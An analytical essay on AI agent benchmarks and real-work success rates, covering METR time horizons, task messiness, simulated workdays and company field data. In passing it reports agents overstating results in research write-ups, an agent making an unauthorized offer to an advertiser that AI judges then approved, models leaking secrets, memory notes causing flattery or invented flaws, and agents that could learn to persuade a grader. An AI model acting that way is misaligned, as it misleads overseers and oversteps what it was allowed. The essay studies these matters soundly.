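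Notes can replace some of this learning. Chen, Shi and colleagues showed in their grid game that an agent can learn to write down what it discovers and use it on the next task. But an agent can apply a note too broadly. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested five recent models with notes from earlier, harmless interactions, some emphasizing empathy and others rigor. With the empathy notes, Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the weaker of two poems in 84% of pairs when the user had written it, up from 52.5% without notes. With the rigor notes, it found nonexistent flaws in 64.5% of sound arguments, up from at most 4% without them. About 92% of the rigor notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, so the models had turned a few experiences into a general policy. A coding agent could make the same error after one demanding code review and reject good patches for weeks.

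Developers can also give an agent new tools and written procedures during a project. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* uses 802 tasks to test whether agents keep their old abilities as the harness grows in this way. Agents sometimes failed tasks they had previously solved, even though their parameters hadn't changed. The largest decline was 34.7%, after the harness gained more specialist agents that the main agent could delegate work to.

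## Vague goals, missing context and slow feedback

A job that takes a person 20 minutes can be harder for an agent than one that takes a person six hours. An engineer who hears that invoice totals "sometimes look off" may remember that the company changed its rounding rule last spring, but an agent doesn't know about the change. If the agent's fix is wrong, people may not notice until the accounts close at the end of the quarter.

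### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure differences like these. They listed 16 features that they expected to be common in real work and to make tasks harder for agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. Five of the features are below, with invented examples from the invoicing product.

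| Feature | When a task has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | It comes from or represents a complete real job that nobody has simplified | A bug that a customer reported |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out | The tax office accepts only ten trial submissions |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily get back to the starting state | An update overwrites old records |
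| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage in the first half of the work | Wrong invoices go out to customers |
| Changing environment | Things that matter change even if the agent does nothing | Orders keep arriving during the repair |

METR's tasks were fairly tidy, partly because of cost. Their mean messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. METR pays people to attempt its tasks so it can measure how long they take. If one mistake can ruin a task, more people fail, and each usable measurement costs more.

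Agents did worse on messier tasks. Each extra point of messiness lowered success on HCAST by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. At an agent's 50% horizon, success would fall to 42%. On METR's typical curve, making the task about one and a half times as long would have the same effect. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain.

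This estimate can't hold for very messy work. For writing a research paper with a messiness score of 9, it would put an agent's success rate about 47 percentage points below its rate on an average METR task of the same length. With a score of 15, the drop would be about 96 points, which is impossible if the agent starts at 50%.

Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function, with a penalty for every test. In the records of individual runs, agents had trouble telling whether their answers were right and tended not to look for information they needed. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file explaining how to use a programming interface, but agents typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after getting an error.

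Kwa and colleagues also compared progress on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. Starting in January 2023, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves. They found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

Critics focused more on the level of performance than on the trend. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are closer to real work. This is a fair criticism of headlines that treat a one-hour horizon as the ability to do an hour of anyone's job. But the messier tasks also tended to be longer, so the 30% figure doesn't isolate the effect of messiness from that of length.

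METR did not comment on Witkin's article. In a January note about criticisms of the time horizon, METR (2026) accepted that its tasks differ from real work in messiness, context and clarity of goals. It defended the long-run growth rate, but not the horizon of any particular model. So the two sides mostly agree that the horizons don't apply directly to messy work, and the open question is whether progress on such work is equally fast.

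The comparison of the two halves is only weak evidence that progress is as fast on messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues designed their checks to detect large differences in trend, and the tasks in both halves are tidy compared with most jobs. Progress on tasks that score 12 for messiness could be much slower without affecting this result. However, the researchers chose features partly because they seemed to trouble the models of the time, so the penalty of 8 points may be too high for later models.

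Later evaluations suggest the 30% figure is dated, but similar weaknesses remain. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. An agent that writes code well can still make these mistakes about what to aim for. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

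### Two hours for whom?

Kwa and colleagues define *context* as information that experienced employees use to complete a task but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. A maintainer fixing a bug remembers similar bugs, knows where to look, and knows whether the company would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers on five issues in METR's own software that its staff had needed to resolve. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also attempted the issues. Their success rates were roughly what METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, and lower than the maintainers' times would suggest.

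"A two-hour task" can therefore mean very different amounts of work. Two hours for a METR contractor could be between seven and 24 minutes for a maintainer. In the other direction, a maintainer's two-hour job could take a contractor between 10 and 36 hours. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, such as Claude Opus 4.6, METR's typical curve gives these predictions:

| Who needs two hours | Time for a contractor | Predicted success |
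|---|---|---|
| A contractor | 2 hours | 82% |
| A maintainer who is 5 times as fast | 10 hours | 54% |
| A maintainer who is 18 times as fast | 36 hours | 28% |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for most jobs. Learning a codebase mostly happens once, so the ratio should shrink as tasks get longer. If a contractor needs three hours to learn the project, a half-hour job takes them seven times as long as it would take a maintainer, but a 40-hour job takes only 8% longer. Five short issues in one organization's software can't show how quickly the ratio falls.

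A related problem is that a "ten-minute task" may include only five minutes of actual work. Witkin quotes METR's review of 50 recordings of contractors working, which found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, many contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Contractor time isn't a perfect measure of difficulty for agents either, because agents and contractors struggle with different things. The contractors often didn't know the tools and had to find out what a particular program or statistical method was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. The easiest issue for the maintainers was adding simple comments to ten files, which took them less than five minutes, but the models failed at it in all 30 runs. The models could, however, reliably add a missing folder-creation step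 to a single stage of a data pipeline.

Epoch AI uses email to explain why a short task can still be hard to hand over to a model. A model can write a polite reply about a possible job in seconds, but it lacks the information about whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free to talk. Access to a calendar solves the second problem. It is much harder to supply what two colleagues agreed over lunch, or what someone has learned about an organization by working there for years. The five minutes a person takes to write the email don't include the time they spent gaining this context.

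Giving agents the missing facts might not be enough. In *Take It From Here*, coding agents failed more than 90% of the time even when they had a correct statement of the requirements.

Some requirements are also so familiar to employees that nobody writes them into the task. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared an agent's success on stated goals with its success on a project's wider standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, and METR reviewed 15 of the results by hand. Of the 11 that failed the original developers' tests, eight had problems with formatting or similar rules, and 10 lacked adequate tests of their own. Of the four that passed, three had formatting or similar problems, and all four lacked adequate tests. With only four passes the comparison is very rough, but the agent apparently did no better on the unstated requirements when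 it met the stated one. Both projects have strict standards, so the gap between passing the tests and meeting the wider standards should be smaller in a more relaxed project.

METR noted in January 2026 that most jobs lasting months require collaboration, whereas its own tasks were all self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person. It therefore couldn't say whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone. In the same note, METR said it does not know why the model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test of freelance software jobs, did not correlate with the price of a job, which should be a decent proxy for the hours it takes an engineer.

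### Work without an answer key

METR's November 2026 measurements, published by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks whose answers can't be judged quickly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. The designer of an evaluation has to guess what future models will find difficult and how they might cheat, and finds out whether the guesses were right only after someone has built the evaluation and run it on several models. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments.

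Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But it adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These statements are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard of quality and "useful" means that METR would want to use the evaluation, since a competent design may still not be worth building. It's also possible that the bar does mean usefulness, and that the best models are so close to it that a general rating can differ from the verdicts on individual designs. On either reading, models improved over the year but hadn't yet produced a design that METR's staff considered useful.

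Newsroom America doesn't give the number of designs, so it's hard to tell how discouraging the zero is. If METR scored ten independent designs and found none useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With a hundred designs, it could be at most 3%. The article also gives no success rate for evaluations designed by people, and METR's researchers presumably reject many of their colleagues' ideas too. It includes a human comparison only for the task on philosophical arguments, and doesn't give the size of the gap.

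In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a dataset of rated arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. No experiment can settle how strong a philosophical argument is, so a test has to compare the model's ratings with human ratings. A model could lose points by reasoning badly or by disagreeing with the raters for a good reason. This matters more as models improve, because people may be wrong in a larger share of the disagreements.

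METR also uses tasks with quick and slow checks to evaluate individual models. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) included Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which an agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model. In the speedrun, the effect of each change can be measured. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1, and strong results on the speedrun were a main reason. But METR limited that conclusion to verifiable tasks. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain.

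### Research with cheap and expensive checks

The most impressive AI research so far is in mathematics, where checking a result can take very little effort. In early December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes how an internal model found a counterexample and a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers. Google DeepMind used a team of agents, guided by a mathematician, to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory.

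Mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, so human working time would be a poor guide to whether AI could solve them. The problems are difficult but have almost no messiness in METR's sense. The goal is exact, most of the relevant context is in published papers, and a failed attempt does no damage.

A reliable checker also lowers the success rate an agent needs to be useful. Suppose an agent finds a valid proof in 1% of attempts. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, which the checker can then identify. Without a checker, someone has to choose among 500 plausible answers, and a random choice is still right only 1% of the time. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to fail together, so the advantage is smaller, but an agent with a low success rate can still be very useful. For some work that is critical or hard to verify, METR wrote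 in a January 2026 note that an agent needs to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using.

Agents have done much worse at open-ended AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

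This task does have an objective score, so a lack of verification can't fully explain the failure. But each check costs money and takes time. An agent that can run only a few dozen experiments must choose them well, whereas an agent with a proof checker can try thousands of poor ideas. The overstated write-ups suggest that the models were also bad at interpreting the feedback they got.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. The agents would have looked successful to a grader who checked only whether the experiments ran. However, two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers may have preferred their own approach.

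Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's superhuman performance where checks are quick and its weak performance where they are slow. I expect quick checks to explain much of the difference, but these results can't show how much.

The mathematical results come partly from internal models that may be much stronger than the public ones Epoch AI tested. Companies also announce the problems their models solve and say little about the ones they don't. Epoch AI set a demanding standard by comparing the models with a method that had already succeeded. Many human research teams with the same budget would probably have failed to match that method.

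The proofs are also not a clean test of transfer, because the companies have published little about how they trained the models, and the training can't be inferred from a finished proof. A proof would be striking evidence that skills carry over to much harder and longer work if the model had practiced mainly on short competition problems. It would be weaker evidence if the model had practiced on thousands of research-level problems graded by a proof checker, since solving another one is close to what it trained for.

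Developers could use a language model to grade work with slow feedback. METR's *Research Update* identifies the quality of such graders as an important unknown. If the graders work well, agents could practice on tasks with vague goals and unstated standards much as they now practice on code. But a model that judges arguments worse than people do may reward the wrong ones, and an agent trained on its scores would learn to write arguments that persuade the grader.

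## Simulated jobs and workdays

Some newer tests simulate a workplace. The agent gets a mailbox, a set of company records and colleagues to ask, and has to work out for itself what needs doing. Programs can still grade much of this work, because the testers built the company and know what its records should contain at the end. *TheAgentCompany*, an early example, simulates a software company with internal websites, a chat system and coworkers. The best agent tested completed 30% of the tasks. Later simulations, including HandsOffBench, involve longer and more connected work.

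### A nine-hour day without a mistake

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) gives agents a nine-hour workday in each of 56 simulated companies. Every company has nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent handles routine requests while coordinating a cross-department project whose subtasks only its colleagues can do. New events arrive during the day, so a plan that was sensible in the morning may need to change.

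An agent solves a workday only if it meets every required responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days (39 of 56) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

All-or-nothing scoring makes small differences in reliability look large. Suppose a workday has 30 requirements, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

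| Chance of meeting each requirement | Days with no mistake |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 55% |
| 99% | 74% |

On these assumptions, Fable 5.2's score corresponds to about 98.8% per requirement, and a score of 20% corresponds to about 94.8%. The difference still matters to an employer, because the weaker agent makes about four times as many mistakes. But a modest improvement in reliability can produce a large jump in scores on these tests.

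If the days were independent, even the best agent would get through five such days in a row without a mistake only 16% of the time. Many employees would also make at least one mistake in a week, so this doesn't show that the agent is worse than a person.

### Full and partial completion

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses both kinds of scoring. It tests computer use on 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the tasks in the original OSWorld. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, check orders against an email account and a bank website, react to an email that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

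The grader checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Epoch AI describes two scores. Full completion, labeled "binary" on the leaderboard, is the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed per task.

In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model, gives a partial score of 72.6%. Most of the difference between 20.6% and 72.6% comes from the change of measure. OpenAI also used a later release of the test and a subset of tasks that work without internet access.

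If $F$ is the full completion rate and $m$ is the average score on the tasks an agent doesn't finish, the partial score is

$$P = F + (1 - F)\,m$$

The last column below gives $m$, calculated from the two published scores.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (June) | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
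| Sai, from the company Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower run | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher run | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra (offline tasks) | not given | 72.6% | – |

Sai has a higher partial score than the lower Opus 5 run but completes fewer tasks. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) treated Sai's 73% partial score as a success rate and concluded that agents could handle roughly three-quarters of such tasks without human intervention. Sai's full completion rate, which Steel.dev lists beside the partial score, is 28%. GPT-6 Astra probably also completes around 30% of tasks, since another Opus 5 run with a partial score of 73% completed 33%.

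The two Opus 5 runs in the table come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard as it stood in early December. They have the same listed settings, but their full completion rates differ by 13 points, or about 14 tasks, and the leaderboard includes no explanation. The gap may come from using different releases of the test, since Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases have different tasks and grading. The best full completion rate has therefore risen from 20.6% in June to between 31% and 44%, which is rapid progress but much less than a rise to 72.6%.

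Partial scores help track progress on tasks that agents almost never finish, and they matter more if a person will complete the job. But an expense claim with all the right documents and the wrong amount may earn most of the credit even though the finance department may reject it.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed coding agents in simulated engineering organizations where 26 colleagues held different parts of the requirements. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behavior but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Giving agents the complete requirements at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points for two of the models, but the share of assignments they completed didn't change.

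Missing information was therefore only part of the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague first, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when someone deferred an answer. Tests also failed for 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed.

### Projects that professionals have already done

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks, rather than inventing the work as testers do for simulated companies. The collection has 1,490 task instances from 55 fields. Where possible, programs compare the agent's files with the expert's, for instance by measuring how far a machined part would deviate from the intended shape.

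Requiring a checkable target removes some of the messiness of the original work. Sun and colleagues would reject "design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no such target, but would accept reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters. An agent that passes has shown that it can do long, specialized work to an exact specification, but not that it can choose what to make, which is often the harder part of a designer's job.

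In June, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness did best, fully passing 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest tier and none of the hardest. In early December, Snorkel AI listed pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen 4. These are for version 1.1 of the test, so changes to the tasks may account for part of the increase. OpenAI reports 59.3% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra without saying which measure it used. The figure could be an average score, which would be higher than the pass rate.

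Two other tests use paid work and rely on people to judge it. The Remote Labor Index draws about 250 projects from the freelance platform Upwork. GDPval has about 200 tasks. According to *ShellBench* (2026), its experts compare a model's work with a professional's in 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. *Work Agents* (2026) lists GDPval's main results as a win rate and a win-or-tie rate. These rates don't measure how often a model completes the task, because experts can prefer a flawed report to a worse one or reject a report the client would have accepted in favor of an excellent one.

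Epoch AI has tested six recent models on its own work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the organization's standard for employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A research organization's standards may be unusually high, and a model can be worth using without meeting them.

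### How well other tests predict a simulated workday

Fable 5.2 came first in ORGWorld and is one of the top two models on Epoch AI's index, but one model's high placement on both is weak evidence that the rankings agree further down.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Mercor, has better data. It gives an agent a day's work in one of 60 occupations, with other AI models playing its coworkers. The tasks are technically easy, but the agent must work out things like whose approval it needs and what it may tell a customer. Across nine models, pass rates correlated at 0.93 with Epoch AI's index, so general test scores predicted very well which models would do better.

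Short tests don't predict how often a model will succeed at long tasks. Leading models completed 79–83% of the short tasks in the original OSWorld, but only about 13–21% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 with Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but passed only 23.3% of the command-line part of Agents' Last Exam. A company can use short tests to choose between two agents and still badly misjudge whether either can do the job.

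Measuring tasks by human working time doesn't solve this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, which is mostly software work. Its successor, Opus 4.7, completed less than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. Neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 completed any that take a person longer than 163 minutes. METR had already found much shorter horizons for visual computer use than for software tasks.

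Discretion may not follow general ability, even in the rankings. In CoworkerBench, models' success at keeping information confidential had a correlation of only 0.30 with Epoch AI's index, compared with 0.87 for all the other checks. Models most often failed by revealing a secret while refusing to share it. The low correlation is based on 36 checks, and its difference from the other correlation becomes statistically uncertain when the models that Barres and colleagues used to select tasks, and newer versions of those models, are excluded. The result is a good reason to test discretion separately, but it does not yet firmly establish that discretion lags behind general progress.

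In one CoworkerBench task, the agent acts as a television programming director whose schedule change displaces an advertiser. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything correctly on one of three attempts. On the other two, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. Across all tasks with three graded attempts, it succeeded at least once on 84.0% and all three times on 50.0%. The second figure better reflects what an employer needs, because a later success would not undo an email already sent to the advertiser.

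The professionals who tried these workdays did worse than the agents, and those who worked alone fully passed only 6.2% of the workdays. They were new to each company and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, so their results are a poor estimate of what an established employee would achieve. On discretion and fairness, where speed should matter less, the average agent did about as well as the professionals.

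### What the simulations leave out

A simulated day ends before most of its consequences would occur. In the television example, a real company would have to honor the unauthorized offer or disappoint a customer, and the director would have to work with an annoyed sales manager the next morning. CoworkerBench counts the offer as a failure, but it scores a harmless slip the same as a lost account if each fails one check.

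Simulated colleagues are also easier to manage than real ones. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated coworkers may be more patient or cooperative than people, and they describe ORGWorld's coworkers as having prewritten lines. They found no significant change in scores when they used different AI models to play the coworkers, which makes it less likely that one model's quirks explain the results. However, all the models could play coworkers as more patient than real people. Real colleagues can also make the work easier. A sales manager who notices the mistake might phone the advertiser before it causes trouble, whereas CoworkerBench's coworkers act only when the agent's actions or a script prompt them.

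The largest omission from these simulations is probably the company's history. According to *WorkWorlds* (2026), earlier simulated companies contain only the systems and data that their tasks need, with no record of past operations or of employees' differing views of the company. In ORGWorld and CoworkerBench, the agent also starts each day fresh, so it never has to deal with the results of an earlier shortcut or remember which supplier's delivery dates are unreliable. Nine hours of simulated work is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could do the job for three months.

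Real jobs also involve juggling many tasks at once. When Microsoft increased the number of simultaneous tasks for agents from 12 to 46, their completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7%. A high score on one assignment at a time might therefore overstate how well an agent would handle an ordinary workday.

### Better skills or more similar practice

Scores on simulated work have risen quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of 600 business workflows across 47 simulated applications, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents may have become better at office work in general, or the developers may have trained them on simulations with similar mailboxes, customer records and graders, in which case the scores rose more than the underlying skill.

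OpenAI's announcement gives some support to the second explanation, since it mentions "targeted training for professional environments." But Astra also improved from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which uses scientific workflows. Practice with office software probably didn't produce most of that gain, although OpenAI may have trained for scientific work as well.

Both explanations can be partly true. Training in Surge AI's office environment seemed to improve agents' software work too, so training on simulations can build skills that carry over. It is unclear how much of the improvement remains when the simulation changes.

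Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their tasks private, but as with METR's private tasks, models could still have practiced on similar work. Fable 5.2 was already available when Wong published ORGWorld, so it is unlikely to have practiced on ORGWorld's companies, but it may still have practiced on other simulated offices.

A better check would be to test models on a new simulation with different software, rules and grader. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by 20 points on the established simulations. An 18-point lead on an equally difficult new one would suggest a general skill, while a three-point lead would suggest that most of the improvement was specific to the familiar format. Developers could get a clearer answer by training two copies of the same model, one with workplace simulations and one with the same amount of other training, and comparing them on real assignments.

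In CoworkerBench, more reasoning reduced failures to do required work by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. Training that rewards finished work and rarely penalizes overstepping could produce this imbalance, and using AI models as graders might make it worse. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to judge workdays without the list of checks, four objected to fewer than 40% of the failed runs. On the two days when GPT-6.2 Astra made the unauthorized offer, the judges approved its work every time.

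## Success on tasks that staff delegate to agents

Researchers at AI companies delegate work to agents every day, and OpenAI and Google have published data on how often the agents succeed. This work involves much of what simulations leave out, such as years of company history and tools that nobody outside the company has seen. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Benchmark results for similar models suggest that the figure should be close to 90%.

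### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* covers its researchers' ordinary sessions with coding agents, so nobody designed the tasks as a test. "Researcher" means any member of the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need for each.

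OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This makes the success rates more accurate for the tasks that remain, but those may not be typical, since the excluded tasks probably include much of the messiest work. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 tasks have unclear outcomes and agents complete 350 of the other 700. The reported rate would be 50%, while the true rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 35% to 65%.

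From January to July, success rates generally rose in several task-length bands. But over the last six months of data, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* (2026) post on November 18, with estimates of the *field success rate*, the share of delegated tasks that agents complete without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

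| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the new figures don't simply extend the September series.

In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," meaning one that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the table, because an agent that sometimes completes a three-day task meets the definition even if it fails most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that people give it.

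Success also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI estimated that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. On METR's typical curve, a drop this large would correspond to tasks about 17 times as long. The two kinds of task may well differ in length, but length is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Monitoring usually means recognizing a known kind of problem, whereas a change to serving code has to work with a large system that other engineers keep changing.

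Udinmwen (2026) writes in TechRadar that the agents failed 75% of the inference coding tasks. That is too harsh, because the 75% includes any task that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

Monitoring also shows that it can be hard to assign a human time to real work. Someone who checks a training run for five minutes every two hours does 20 minutes of work in an eight-hour shift, but is on duty the whole time. An estimate of eight hours would put this fairly easy task in or above the longest band in the table and raise the success rate there.

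### Better agents or different tasks

Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but researchers may also have changed what they delegated. OpenAI warned that its figures don't isolate changes in the agents' ability. In an extreme case, a change in the tasks alone could produce most of the rise. If all the delegated work had been serving code in March and 39% had been monitoring by October, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

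The real change was surely smaller. In OpenAI's September data, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and kept growing, though use of agents for monitoring and technical help also rose notably. According to the September post, researchers also delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time, which would tend to lower success rates. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

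Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect. A three-hour task might have been a precisely described code change in March and "find out why this run is worse than last week's" in October. If researchers gave agents vaguer work as their trust in the agents grew, the agents improved more than the table suggests.

The field success rate also depends on how much staff lose when an agent fails. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. With so many agents running in parallel, a researcher loses little by trying one on a task it will probably fail. Such attempts lower the field success rate, even though they may be sensible.

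Anthropic's measure avoids part of the problem by covering all of its AI research and development work, not only the tasks that staff delegate. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February, with each task weighted by human working time. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The percentage isn't comparable to OpenAI's, which covers only delegated work. If agents succeed on 46% of delegated work but staff delegate only half of their work, agents complete 23% of the total. Anthropic's figure also depends partly on ratings by Claude, and it allows supervision that OpenAI might count as intervention.

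### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) checks benchmark horizons against the companies' internal data. Naam compares the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on benchmarks with the equivalent length in the field.

The benchmark data start from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index because METR hasn't measured a time horizon for every model. If a model has only an index score, its horizon can be estimated from the rough relationship between the two measures in models that have both. The field data come from OpenAI's November post and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

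| Benchmark horizon | Field horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to OpenAI's models: about 6.6 hours | OpenAI: about 12 minutes | 33 |
| Matched to Google's models: about 6.2 hours | Google: about 9 minutes | 41 |
| Frontier on September 1: 26.7 hours | OpenAI: about 12 minutes | 133 |
| Frontier on September 1: 26.7 hours | Google: about 9 minutes | 177 |

Naam reports the ratios and the 26.7-hour figure. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives the field horizons of 12 and nine minutes. Multiplying those horizons by 33 and 41 gives the matched benchmark horizons, if Naam used the same field horizons throughout.

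The frontier ratios are about four times as large because they compare the benchmark horizon of one set of models with the field horizon of another. The 26.7-hour benchmark horizon is an estimate for the strongest models on September 1, while the field horizon describes the models that staff used, which had estimated benchmark horizons of six or seven hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of four represents about seven months of progress. The ratio of 133 therefore combines a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work with a fourfold gap between models, and only the 33-fold gap is relevant to transfer.

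OpenAI's two length bands allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. Suppose that a typical task in each band is at its geometric midpoint, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 for the longer one. METR's logistic formula then gives a slope of

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65}}{\ln 2} \approx 0.66$$

and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. The 80% horizon is $(1/4)^{1/0.66}$ times as long, or about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure.

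An agent completes almost half of three-hour tasks but reaches 80% success only on tasks as short as 12 or 16 minutes, because success in the field falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR's typical slope is steeper, at 0.86, and its 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons. The matched 80% horizon of 6.6 hours therefore corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. Comparing horizons at 80% rather than 50% roughly doubles the apparent gap.

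Google's conclusions also suggest that agents remain well short of doing research by themselves. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are being automated while people remain involved.

Naam attributes the gap mostly to the benchmarks' need for automatic grading, which favors clear-cut tasks over the messy ones common in real jobs. That probably explains part of the gap, but the ratio also depends on how Naam and the companies measured each side of it.

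### Errors in the benchmark horizons

An index score is an indirect way to estimate a time horizon. Two models with the same score can differ in how well they handle long software tasks, because the index also measures other skills. The ratio could therefore be too high or too low for any one company.

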